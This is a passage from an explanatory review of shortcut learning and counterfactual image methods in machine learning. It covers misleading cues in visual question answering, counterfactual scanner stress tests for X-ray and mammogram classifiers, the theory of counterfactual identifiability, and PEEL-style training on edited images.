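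The same damage had very different effects in different settings. Impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels, lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by 29.1 points when it was the only damage, but by 7.0 and 12.4 points in two of the simulated settings, probably because other damage was already causing the network to misclassify many of the pictures. Robustness tests usually apply one kind of damage at a time, so they can be a poor guide to conditions where several kinds occur together.

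Mistakes in the graph did surprisingly little harm. Leaving out up to four arrows raised the average error by about 0.4 points, and including unnecessary arrows barely raised it. But Drenkow and colleagues changed only the arrows and kept every variable in the data. If nobody recorded the vulture's pose, no adjustment could separate its effect from that of the sky. They used simulated data because public photo collections usually lack camera settings, so the method's accuracy on real photographs remains untested.

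### Misleading clues in questions about pictures

Multimodal models answer questions about pictures in words, so there are too many possible shortcuts to choose in advance. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started from errors instead. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave wrong answers to 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing tests. GPT-4o then suggested which errors came from a shortcut, and human reviewers accepted 194. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine and the model answers that it is raining.

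For each accepted error, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the misleading feature and one without it. An image generator made ten pictures from each description. Yang and colleagues kept the error if at least one of three models was at least 30 points less accurate on the pictures with the feature. This left 124 shortcuts, each with its original picture and ten generated ones.

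The generator created each scene from scratch, so comparing the two sets of images can show only the feature's average effect. The selection rule also admits some false positives. A model that is right half the time with or without the feature would meet the 30-point threshold by chance in 13% of cases. With three such models, if their results were independent, at least one would meet it about a third of the time. The human review makes false positives less likely, but some of the 124 shortcuts may not be real.

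All 15 models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't cover models from late 2026. The table shows six of the 15.

| Model | Original pictures with a misleading feature | Generated pictures with the feature | Random questions from the same tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
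| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

Every model did worse than guessing on the original pictures. This is partly expected, because Yang and colleagues chose only questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, and other models tend to give the same wrong answers. The last column comes from different questions, so the gap to it partly reflects differences in difficulty and does not isolate the effect of the misleading feature.

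A warning about misleading features raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original pictures from 16.1% to 41.9% and lowered it by only two points on random questions. Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained two smaller models on some of the shortcuts and tested them on others.

| Fine-tuned on | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unseen shortcuts | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, random questions | Llama-3.2-11B, unseen shortcuts | Llama-3.2-11B, random questions |
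|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Original pictures | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Generated pictures with the feature | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Generated pictures and random questions | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Yang and colleagues suggest the models learned a general skill of looking at the whole scene. But in every generated training picture, the most striking feature suggests a wrong answer. A model could therefore improve on unseen shortcuts just by learning to distrust the obvious answer, which would also explain why it got worse at random questions. For Qwen, training on the generated pictures would help overall only if at least about a quarter of all questions contained such a trap. The 194 errors that people accepted were 0.35% of the original questions, although that count includes only traps that led GPT-4o to a wrong answer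 and that it identified itself.

*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models on 300 questions about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations. Each model answered a question and explained its answer. An image editor then changed a feature that the explanation had cited, and the model answered again. For instance, one model identified a racket by its strings. After the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still mentioned strings.

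This test concerns the evidence cited in a model's explanation rather than the context the model should ignore. An unchanged answer can be correct if other evidence still supports it, but the explanation must fit the edited picture. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 60% of the tests, GLM-4.6V passed 57%, and four other models passed between 44% and 51%. The scores depend partly on which language model picks the features and judges the answers. Gemini's score fell to 54% when GPT-5.2 replaced Qwen3 in this role. Ding and colleagues treat a failure as evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, but they don't treat a pass as proof that the model reached its answer the way it described.

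## X-rays and mammograms as another scanner would have made them

Hospitals usually record which machine made a scan and the sex of the patient. A generator trained on scans with these records can redraw a patient's scan as if another machine had made it. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) used redrawn scans to estimate how a classifier's performance would change on another scanner, and compared the estimates with results on real patients.

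The counterfactual images are meant as an alternative to the usual stress tests, which change the brightness, contrast or sharpness of familiar scans. Training often includes similar changes, so a classifier can pass these tests and still fail on scans from a new machine.

### A deep structural causal model of a scan

A deep structural causal model is an SCM whose functions are neural networks. Pawlowski and colleagues introduced such models in 2020 and tried them on handwritten digits and brain scans. For chest X-rays, Stammel and colleagues assume that the scanner and the recorded sex both affect the image and that neither affects the other:

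image = *f*(scanner, recorded sex, *U*).

For mammograms, only the scanner appears. Everything else about the patient, including anatomy, age and disease, belongs to the noise *U*.

The function *f* is a hierarchical variational autoencoder (HVAE). Its encoder turns a scan into numbers *z* at several levels of detail, and its decoder rebuilds the scan from *z*, the scanner and the recorded sex. In the design by De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, the decoder gives each pixel an average value *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*. The pixel's actual value is *x* = *μ* + *σε*, where *ε* is the remaining noise. The three counterfactual steps then work as follows:

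1. Abduction: the encoder infers *z* from the patient's scan, and the program computes *ε* = (*x* − *μ*)/*σ* for each pixel.
2. Action: the program changes the scanner from, say, IDC to Philips.
3. Prediction: the decoder computes a new average *μ′* and standard deviation *σ′* from the same *z*, and the new pixel value is *μ′* + *σ′ε*.

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.52, and the decoder's average and standard deviation for the original scanner are 0.50 and 0.04. Then *ε* is 0.5. If the average and standard deviation are 0.60 and 0.06 for the other scanner, the new value is 0.63. When *σ* is the same for both scanners, as in the experiments by Pawlowski and colleagues, the new value is *x* + (*μ′* − *μ*). Fine details that the decoder can't reproduce therefore carry over from the original scan, but so do any traces of the original scanner that the decoder misses.

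The decoder can also learn to ignore the scanner setting if *z* already contains the look of the original scanner, so changing the setting has little effect. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found that this can happen even when the decoder uses the setting correctly to generate new images. To fix this, they fine-tuned the generator until separate networks could recognize the new attribute in the edited image. On brain scans edited to change sex, this raised the sex classifier's AUC from 0.82 to 0.99. But the same networks were used for fine-tuning and scoring, so part of the gain may come from patterns that only those networks respond to.

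### Generated scans and real patients

Stammel and colleagues took their X-rays from PadChest, a public collection of over 160,000 images, and over 290,000 mammograms from EMBED. They trained classifiers to detect pneumonia in the X-rays and to sort the mammograms into four categories of breast density. For every training set, they trained nine classifiers, using three standard network designs with three random starting points each.

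Each X-ray classifier learned from scans by one manufacturer (Philips or IDC), from patients of one recorded sex, or from one combination of the two. Its test then used the opposite group. The mammogram classifiers all learned from one scanner model, the Selenia Dimensions, and were tested on three others. Stammel and colleagues measured how performance changed from familiar test scans to three kinds of unfamiliar ones:

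- **Generated scans:** familiar patients' scans, redrawn for the new scanner or recorded sex.
- **Real scans:** scans of other patients from the new group. For X-rays, these patients matched the familiar ones in age group and in how many had pneumonia. For mammograms, they matched in breast density.
- **Perturbed scans:** familiar scans with a change in gamma (which mainly affects mid-tones), contrast, brightness, sharpness or blur, each at one fixed strength.

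The generated and real test sets had the same size and the same mix of labels. For example, classifiers trained on IDC scans were tested on 6,179 real Philips scans, of which 121 showed pneumonia.

The table shows how well the changes on generated or perturbed scans agreed with those on real scans. The correlation *r* is 1 if the estimated and real changes lie on a rising straight line. Kendall's *τ* is the share of pairs of results that the estimated and real changes put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The last column shows how often the generated scans gave the right direction of change.

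| Shift | Results compared | *r*, generated | *r*, best perturbation | *τ*, generated | *τ*, best perturbation | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 18 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 100% |
| Recorded sex | 18 | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.36 or less | 83% |
| X-ray scanner and recorded sex | 36 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 100% |
| Mammography scanner | 27 | 0.69 | lower | 0.53 | lower | 96% |

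Performance on X-rays was measured by average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a classifier ranks patients with pneumonia above the others. Average precision fell substantially on real Philips scans. The estimates from generated scans were off by 0.017 on average, compared with at least 0.041 for the perturbations. On IDC scans, performance improved. The generated scans also showed an improvement, while the perturbations did not reliably show one. However, the average error for generated scans (0.032) was about the same as for blurring (0.031).

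The mammography results are weaker. The generated scans usually predicted the right direction of change but underestimated the drop, especially for the Senograph 2000D. Their average error in AUC for that scanner was 0.031, hardly better than the 0.033 from changing the gamma. For the Lorad Selenia, every perturbation had a smaller error than the generated scans. The generated scans were clearly better only for the Clearview CSm, with an error of 0.003 compared with at least 0.013 for the perturbations. If the scanner setting had too little effect on the generator's output, the generated scans would underestimate drops, though there may be other reasons.

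### Pooling shifts of opposite sign

The correlation of 0.93 combines nine classifiers tested on Philips scans, where performance fell, with nine tested on IDC scans, where it rose. That alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose both the generated and the real scans show an average change of −4 points for one group of classifiers and +4 for the other. Suppose also that the differences within each group are unrelated between the two tests, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Then

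*r* = 4² / (4² + 1²) = 0.94,

even though the generated scans give no information about which of the nine classifiers will do best on a given scanner.

Kendall's *τ* is consistent with this. Eighteen classifiers form 153 pairs, of which 81 have one member from each group. If the generated scans order those 81 pairs correctly and the other 72 no better than chance, *τ* is about 81/153 = 0.53. The measured *τ* was 0.49. So the X-ray scanner results are evidence that generated scans can be used to identify which change of scanner is harmful, but not that they can be used to pick the most robust classifier for a particular scanner. The nine classifiers in each group may have been too similar to rank.

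The evidence for ranking is stronger for the other X-ray shifts. For recorded sex, *τ* was 0.70, so the average *τ* within the two groups must have been at least about 0.35. For the combined shifts, differences between the four groups could account for a *τ* of at most 0.77, but *τ* was 0.83. For mammography, differences between the three scanners could explain the entire *τ* of 0.53. Stammel and colleagues report no significance tests because the pooled results aren't independent.

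The comparison with perturbations also favours the generator, because it was trained on images from the target scanners. Its training data included no diagnoses and no test patients, but it could learn what a Philips scan looks like. The perturbations had a fixed strength and used no information about the target scanners. A fairer baseline would have adjusted the brightness and contrast of familiar scans to match unlabelled scans from the target scanner.

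The method could therefore help a hospital that has many scans from a new machine but few diagnoses for them. It can't predict performance on a scanner whose images the generator has never seen, and Stammel and colleagues limit their conclusion to "specific, represented distribution shifts". Newer generators may need fewer images. Xing and colleagues adapted a generator trained on one X-ray collection to another, and could change the patient's apparent sex in a controlled way using only 10% of the new collection's training images.

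The assumed graph is also a problem because it treats the noise as independent of the scanner. The noise includes disease, and pneumonia appears in 6.1% of the familiar Philips test scans but 2.0% of the IDC ones. If the training data have a similar imbalance, the generator could learn signs of pneumonia as part of how Philips scans look and add them when it redraws an IDC scan. Matching the real test patients by diagnosis does not correct what the generator has learned.

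Agreement on average performance also can't show that any individual redrawn scan is right, because the real scans in the comparison come from other patients.

### Changing the recorded sex

A hospital could see how a patient's X-ray would look from another scanner by scanning the patient on both machines. No comparable procedure defines what the X-ray would have looked like if the patient had been of the other sex. Anatomy would differ, but it is unclear whether height, occupation and medical history should differ too.

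Xing and colleagues therefore describe such an intervention as a "counterfactual appearance query" rather than a physical action, meaning a question about how the image would look with the features associated with the other recorded sex in the data. Stammel and colleagues take a similar view and warn that these features may include shortcuts or differences in how the scans were taken, as well as anatomy. If technicians positioned men and women differently, for instance, the generator could change the position along with the anatomy.

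A drop in performance after the edit therefore shows that a classifier is sensitive to something associated with recorded sex, but not that biological sex caused the drop. The broader effect may still be the useful one for a hospital that wants to know whether a classifier trained mostly on men will work for women, provided the same associations hold in its patients.

### Composition, reversibility and effectiveness

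The true counterfactual scan is almost never available, so researchers check whether generated scans have properties that every counterfactual must have. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) derives three tests from Pearl's axioms. Let *f*(*x*, *a*, *a′*) be the edited version of image *x* when its attributes change from *a* to *a′*, and let *A* be a function that reads the attributes off an image.

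- **Composition:** changing nothing leaves the image as it was, *f*(*x*, *a*, *a*) = *x*.
- **Reversibility:** changing an attribute and changing it back restores the image, *f*(*f*(*x*, *a*, *a′*), *a′*, *a*) = *x*. This assumes that the noise can be recovered exactly from the image.
- **Effectiveness:** the edited image has the new attributes, *A*(*f*(*x*, *a*, *a′*)) = *a′*.

For the first two tests, the score is the distance between the original image and the result. For effectiveness, a trained classifier usually replaces *A*.

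No single score is enough to judge a counterfactual image generator. In an experiment on coloured digits, a program that always returned the original image had perfect composition and reversibility, but its effectiveness was 10.5% when the task was to change the digit, about the same as guessing. A generator that drew a new image without using the original reached 97.1% effectiveness, but its composition error was more than three times that of the same generator with its encoder. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) concludes that the three scores can't determine the best generator unless one generator is clearly best on all three.

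Improving one score can also worsen another. Monteiro and colleagues used a generator with 42 groups of latent variables to make people in photographs smile or stop smiling. Keeping all 42 groups from the original photograph gave an effectiveness of 0.85 and a composition error of 3.7. Keeping only eight raised the effectiveness to 0.93 but also raised the composition error to 20.9, which means the faces changed more than they should have.

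The tests can detect edits that change too much. When each digit had its own range of colours in training, changing the digit also changed the colour, with an average colour error of 10.7% of the scale. Giving 1% of the digits a random colour and rebalancing the data reduced the error to 2.3%, compared with 1.3% when digit and colour were unrelated in training. But the classifiers used to measure effectiveness can learn the same shortcuts as the generator. When Monteiro and colleagues trained such a classifier on the biased data, its accuracy on digits fell from 99.2% to 90.7%, though the ranking of the generators hardly changed.

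Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, added measures of realism and of whether an edit changes no more than necessary. They left out reversibility because some changes can't be undone. The HVAE did best on most of their datasets and measures, and Stammel and colleagues cite this benchmark to support their choice of generator. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) leaves out composition instead, because it is poorly defined for generators that exaggerate the requested attribute.

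Even a leading generator can change features it was meant to preserve. When Xing and colleagues used an HVAE to change only the direction from which an X-ray was taken, a classifier recognized the recorded sex in just 73.4% of the images. With their own generator, RadCF, the figure was 94.8%. *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (2025) reports that, for several brain regions, every generator tested made larger errors on features it should have left alone than on the one it was supposed to change.

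A generator can also pass all three soundness tests and still produce the wrong counterfactual. Suppose brightness averages 0.3 on scanner A and 0.7 on scanner B, with the same small, symmetric spread around each average. A patient's scan from A has brightness 0.35. One generator keeps the scan 0.05 above average and gives 0.75 for B. Another reverses the difference and gives 0.65. Both values are typical of B, and both generators leave the scan unchanged if the scanner stays the same and recover 0.35 when switching back. They produce the same overall distribution of scans, so no number of ordinary scans from A and B can show which generator is right.

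### What images and a causal graph can't determine

Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, prove that images and their labels almost never determine the distribution of counterfactual images. Adding a correct causal graph is still not enough, because different SCMs can fit the same graph and data but imply different counterfactuals.

They give two reasons. The first concerns features without labels. Suppose half of the young people and half of the old people in a set of portraits are smiling. In one SCM, age has no effect on smiling. In another, making a person older always turns a smile into a neutral face and vice versa. Half of each age group smiles under both SCMs, so the portraits look the same, but the two SCMs predict different expressions for every face edited from young to old.

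The second reason applies even to labelled features. In Pan and Bareinboim's invented population, age affects hair colour, and 20% of young men and 40% of old men have grey hair. How likely is it that a young man without grey hair would have it if he were old?

Suppose 20 of 100 men would have grey hair when young and 40 would have it when old. If the 20 who are grey when young would also be grey when old, the other 20 must come from the remaining 80, so the probability that a man who is not grey when young would be grey when old is 20/80 = 0.25. If none of the 20 would be grey when old, all 40 must come from the remaining 80, and the probability is 40/80 = 0.5. The data and the graph allow any value from 0.25 to 0.5. The probability is 0.4 in the SCM that Pan and Bareinboim treat as true, but 0.25 in another SCM that fits equally well.

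One response is to add assumptions. If ageing never turns grey hair back to its original colour, the answer must be 0.25. In the SCM with 0.4, 12 of the 100 men would have grey hair only when young, which seems unrealistic. For the two scanners, one could assume that the brighter of two scans stays brighter after the change, which rules out the generator that reverses the differences.

De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, extended such an ordering assumption from single numbers to whole images. Their method looks for the way of turning random noise into images that minimizes the total squared distance the noise moves. Under certain mathematical conditions, and if the noise is independent of the attributes, this way is unique and preserves order in a generalized sense.

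They tested the method by giving it one point on an ellipse and having it generate the others, a task where the true counterfactuals are known. The average error was 0.76%, compared with 607% for an earlier method under the same causal assumptions. On chest X-rays, where the true counterfactuals are unknown, the method did better than a similar generator without the constraint when changing recorded race, but worse when changing disease. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues warn that good soundness scores aren't evidence of causal validity. Ordinary scans can't confirm the ordering assumption either, but scanning the same patients or test objects on both machines could check it.

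Pan and Bareinboim's own response is to ask for less. The user first chooses which labelled features matter, such as gender, age and hair colour. A generator is then "counterfactually consistent" for these features if it meets two conditions:

- It reproduces the observed distribution of images and labels.
- The probability it gives to each counterfactual combination of the chosen features lies within the range that the data and the graph allow.

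They prove that any SCM that fits the data and obeys the graph meets this standard. A generator that ages young men without grey hair passes if it gives grey hair to 25% or 40% of them, and fails if it gives grey hair to none. It must also never change their gender, because age has no effect on gender in the graph.

Pan and Bareinboim tried this on images of digits in which both the digit and its colour affect whether a blue bar appears at the top. If a red 3 with a bar becomes a 6, the colour must stay red and the bar must disappear at least 66% of the time. Their generator stayed within the limits in all four runs. Sauer and Geiger's generator kept both the colour and the bar, because it treats the features as separate mechanisms that don't affect one another. It passed when the task was to remove the bar, which affects neither the digit nor the colour.

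The disease is the most important feature in a scanner test. If pneumonia were a labelled feature in the graph, unaffected by the scanner, a consistent generator would have to preserve every patient's diagnosis. But the generator used by Stammel and colleagues was trained without diagnoses. This makes the method practical where labels are scarce, but it also means the consistency guarantee doesn't cover pneumonia. If redrawing a scan removed the signs of the disease, the patient would still be labelled as having pneumonia, and the classifier's failure to detect it would be counted as an error.

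## Training on edited images when some edits are missing or wrong

An edit that erases the signs of disease distorts the score when the image is used for testing, but it does more damage in training because the classifier learns from an image that no longer matches its label. This risk matters more now that software chooses and checks the edits as well as making them.

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023), an early system of this kind, only tested classifiers. It captioned a photograph, used a language model to change one element of the caption, such as the background or an adjective, and used an image generator to edit the photograph to match. Automatic filters discarded caption edits that were too close in meaning to the label, and pictures whose change didn't fit the change in the caption. In one example, a ResNet-50 correctly labelled a photograph of huskies pulling a sled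 "dog sled", but when Pomeranians replaced the huskies, its top three labels were all dog breeds. The filters did not directly check that the sled was still in the picture.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) introduces PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), a method that uses such edits for training. If valid edits varied every shortcut independently of the label, a classifier could gain nothing from shortcuts. In practice, the edits cover only some shortcuts, and the validator, a program that checks each edit, sometimes accepts one that altered the object. Alavi worked out how each problem affects a simple classifier.

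### Adding up the evidence

In Alavi's model there are two equally common labels. The core feature points to the correct label with probability *p*, and each shortcut does so with its own probability, independently of the others once the label is fixed. The strength of a feature is the logarithm of its odds of being right:

*s* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

With unlimited data, a linear classifier trained with the usual logistic loss adds up these strengths. For an image whose core feature points to the correct label, the margin is

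*M* = *s*(core) + Σ *s*(uncovered shortcuts that agree with the label) − Σ *s*(uncovered shortcuts that are reversed).

The classifier is right exactly when *M* is positive. A shortcut is covered if the edits set it at random in every training image. A covered shortcut predicts the label correctly half the time, so its strength is log(0.5/0.5) = 0 and it adds nothing to the sum.

Suppose the core is reliable 90% of the time (strength 2.20), shortcut A 95% (2.94) and shortcut B 80% (1.39). The table gives the margin for each combination.

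| Shortcuts covered by edits | Neither reversed | Only A reversed | Only B reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.53 | 0.64 | 3.76 | −2.13 |
| B | 5.14 | −0.75 | 5.14 | −0.75 |
| A | 3.58 | 3.58 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| A and B | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

Without edits, the classifier correctly labels images with only A reversed, but only because B supports the core, giving a margin of 2.20 + 1.39 − 2.94 = 0.64. Covering B lowers the margin to −0.75. A now outweighs the core, so the classifier follows A on every image.

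The worst margin improves from −2.13 to −0.75, but a negative margin still means a wrong answer, so worst-group accuracy stays at zero. The number of failing groups rises from one to two. Alavi proves that covering more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model, though it can lower accuracy on other groups.

If the edits cover only shortcut A, the classifier gets every group right, because the core feature outweighs shortcut B. In general, the edits cover enough shortcuts once the core feature outweighs all the uncovered ones combined, so it makes sense to cover the strongest shortcut first.

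Robustness reduces accuracy on familiar data. In this example, the core feature is wrong in 10% of images, and the shortcuts can help classify those images correctly. All four groups exclude such images. On the training distribution, the classifier trained without edits is right on 96.7% of images. After edits cover A, it always predicts the class that the core feature indicates, and its accuracy falls to 90%.

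### When fixing one shortcut makes another worse

Alavi's rule may explain an effect that Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found experimentally in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They built the UrbanCars dataset by pasting cars onto street or country scenes and adding a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell urban body types, such as sedans, from country ones, such as trucks. In the training images, the background and the second object each match the car's type 95% of the time.

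Li and colleagues trained networks with group DRO and varied which shortcuts had labels. The accuracies below follow from the gaps they report.

| Training | Only background reversed | Only second object reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, background labels | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, object labels | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO, both kinds of label | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

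When labels were available for only one shortcut, accuracy fell by 17 or 18 points on images where only the other shortcut was reversed, but rose on images where both were reversed. This matches Alavi's model, in which a shortcut can support the right answer as well as undermine it.

Li and colleagues describe the effect as greater reliance on the remaining shortcut, but the lower accuracy alone doesn't establish that. In the worked example, covering B leaves A's weight unchanged, and the classifier does worse with A reversed because B no longer offsets A. In another version of the model, with noiseless training data and very long training, the remaining shortcuts gain weight relative to the whole.

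The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to every validation picture lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, but raised its accuracy on cartons. When they retrained only the last layer, the increase on cartons was 30 points with ordinary training and 36 points after training on either repainted textures or replaced backgrounds. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the six-point difference is three pictures.

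Their own remedy trains a separate last layer for each kind of edit, then weights the layers by the kind of change an image appears to show. Someone must still name the shortcuts in advance. On UrbanCars, accuracy in all three reversed groups stayed within six points of accuracy on the familiar mix.

### How many bad edits can training tolerate?

Suppose an edit replaces a gull with a warbler but keeps the label "waterbird". If the validator accepts it, Alavi calls it a false accept. When a share *δ* of accepted edits are false accepts, the core's reliability in the training data falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *δ*) + (1 − *p*)*δ*.

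In the example with A covered, that is 0.9 − 0.8*δ*. The core still outweighs B as long as this stays above B's reliability of 0.8, so training tolerates a false-accept rate of up to 12.5%. The general limit is

*δ*\* = (*p* − σ(*R*)) / (2*p* − 1),

where *R* is the total strength of the uncovered shortcuts and σ(*R*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*R*)). If edits cover both shortcuts, *R* is zero and the limit rises to 50%. The limit is lower when one label is rarer than the other, because the classifier then leans towards the common label.

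When the training data contain no noise, a single false accept can be enough to make a network misclassify a whole group. Suppose every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, and an editor turns one cow into a camel without changing the grass or the label. The training set now has a camel on grass labelled "cow". A network that fits this image and uses only the animal and the ground will misclassify real camels on grass. In Alavi's simulation, one such error among 1,000 training points reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps.

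Including one genuine picture of a camel on grass protects against this by giving the core some weight again. Penalizing large weights also helps, as it did for group DRO on Waterbirds. The simulated classifier tolerated five false accepts per 1,000 with a moderate penalty and 30 with a strong one.

### An editor that guesses the context

Even when each edit is harmless on its own, the edits together can leave part of a shortcut uncovered. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) shows this with an invented example about product reviews. The label is whether a review is helpful, and the unwanted variable is the reviewer's opinion of the product. Nine in ten reviewers are straightforward, writing in a positive tone if they like the product and a negative tone if they don't. Sarcastic reviewers write in a positive tone when they dislike it and a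 neutral tone when they like it.

Half of the reviewers like the product, so a review with a positive tone comes from a straightforward fan with probability 0.9 and from a sarcastic critic with probability 0.1. An editor who always assumes the more likely case will rewrite the review in a negative tone. But if the writer was a sarcastic critic, the counterfactual review, in which the writer likes the product, has a neutral tone. The editor never makes this edit, so the edited pairs don't require a classifier to treat the positive and neutral versions alike.

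Mouli and colleagues prove that training on such guesses never imposes a stronger invariance than training on all possible counterfactuals, and can impose a weaker one. To avoid this, they propose sampling the context according to its probability or covering every likely context.

The same problem arises in images when the green on a cow's flank could be either mud or light reflected from the grass. An editor that always treats it as reflected light will remove it when moving the cow to sand, so the training set will contain no edited images of cows on sand with green mud on their flanks. A validator would accept all of these edits because each still shows a cow.

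### Results with exact edits

PEEL repeats the following steps until it finds no new shortcut:

1. Propose kinds of edit, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
2. Apply them to held-out images and keep those that the validator accepts.
3. Measure how far each kind of edit moves the classifier's score, and keep the kinds that move it significantly more than irrelevant changes such as a horizontal flip.
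4. Check 50 accepted edits of each remaining kind. Drop the kind if more than 15% of its edits could be bad, judging by a 95% upper confidence bound.
5. Retrain on edited images, with a penalty for giving different predictions before and after the edit.

In the simulations, Alavi compared the margin rule with classifiers fitted to 100,000 examples. The rule and the classifiers disagreed on 0.39% of 7,680 groups, and every disagreement was close to a tie. Covering another shortcut made a group fail in 98.4% of the cases where it should have. The share fell to 35% when only half of the training examples were edited, because covered shortcuts then keep some of their weight. The simulated data satisfy the model's assumptions, so these results mainly confirm the mathematics.

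A harder test used small photographs of cats and dogs with four added shortcuts: a corner patch, a tint, a coloured border and a faint grating. Each agreed with the label 95% of the time. A ResNet-18 trained without edits reached 99.2% accuracy on familiar images and 0% on the worst group. Training with edits to all four shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%. When a shortcut left out of the edits disagreed with the label, adding edits to one that agreed with it lowered accuracy by 32.7 points on average, as the theory predicts.

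Covering another shortcut lowered accuracy by 8.5 points in groups whose reversed shortcuts were all covered already, although the theory predicts no effect. The loss came from images where the animal was hard to recognize and the remaining shortcuts had been giving the right answer. False accepts also lowered accuracy gradually, whereas the formula has a sharp limit.

PEEL found all four shortcuts in every run and reached 71.3% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 60.8% without the check in step 4. Its accuracy on familiar images was 73.4%, about 26 points lower than with ordinary training, so it is a poor choice unless the shortcuts are likely to change.

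When many shortcuts support the same answer, measuring changes in the score works better than counting changed answers. With eight shortcuts in the cat and dog images, randomizing one rarely changed an answer. A version of PEEL that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while the score-based version found all eight in every run.

Alavi then made a version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts, a background that matches the bird 95% of the time and a watermark that matches it 90% of the time. The first row below shows ordinary training, and blanks mark figures that Alavi doesn't report separately.

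| Shortcuts covered by edits | Only background reversed | Only watermark reversed | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | | 85.8% |
| Both | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.2% |

Partial coverage did far more good than harm here, but it made training sensitive to wrongly accepted edits. With only the background covered, a 5% false-accept rate lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi had predicted that training would tolerate a rate of 10% with the background covered and 50% with both shortcuts covered. Correcting for the small share of waterbirds (21%) lowers these limits to 3% and 21%. The corrected limits fit the results, but Alavi derived the correction after seeing the first prediction fail.

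PEEL reached 98.2% on this dataset, compared with 89.6% for the best method that used group labels. But its list of possible edits was short and included exact versions of both shortcuts, so there was much less to discover than there would be in ordinary photographs. Step 4 also relied on the true composition of each image, which is known only because software assembled the images.

### Results with generated edits

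A second version of PEEL identifies suspect features itself instead of starting from a list. It compares images that are difficult for the classifier with those it classifies most confidently, and language models describe how the contexts of the two groups differ. If difficult landbirds are often photographed by the sea, for instance, the background becomes a suspect feature. Either a language model matches each suspect feature to an exact edit that Alavi has supplied, or an image generator makes the edit.

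The table gives worst-group accuracy. UrbanCars has the two shortcuts described above. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair and the shortcut is gender. Spawrious shows dogs in different locations and has two settings, one with a simpler link between breed and location and one with a more complex link. ShortcutProbe is an existing method that retrains the last layer without edited images or group labels.

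| Method | Two-shortcut Waterbirds | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, simpler | Spawrious, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.5% | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 55.1% | 34.1% |
| Exact edits, suggested by mistakes | 98.0% | 93.5% | 94.1% | not available | not available | not available |
| Generated edits | 78.9% | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% | 73.2% | 46.5% |
| ShortcutProbe | not run | 85.6% | 88.5% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 32.7% |
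| Best method with group labels | 89.6% | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 80.1% | 44.1% |

With exact edits, PEEL beats every method that uses group labels, though its lead on Waterbirds is only 1.3 points and Alavi did not tune the other methods. The language model chose from three exact edits, so this experiment tests how well edits are selected. In the first round, the statistical test rejected none of the suspects, so it contributed little to the selection. It also accepted 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing a forest with another forest. Adding a placebo to the comparison removed these false positives and left the final choices unchanged.

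Training on generated edits, the more realistic case, improved on ERM on five of the six benchmarks and gave the best result on the complex version of Spawrious. ShortcutProbe did better on Waterbirds, UrbanCars and CelebA. On CelebA, two of the three runs kept no edits and returned the ERM classifier.

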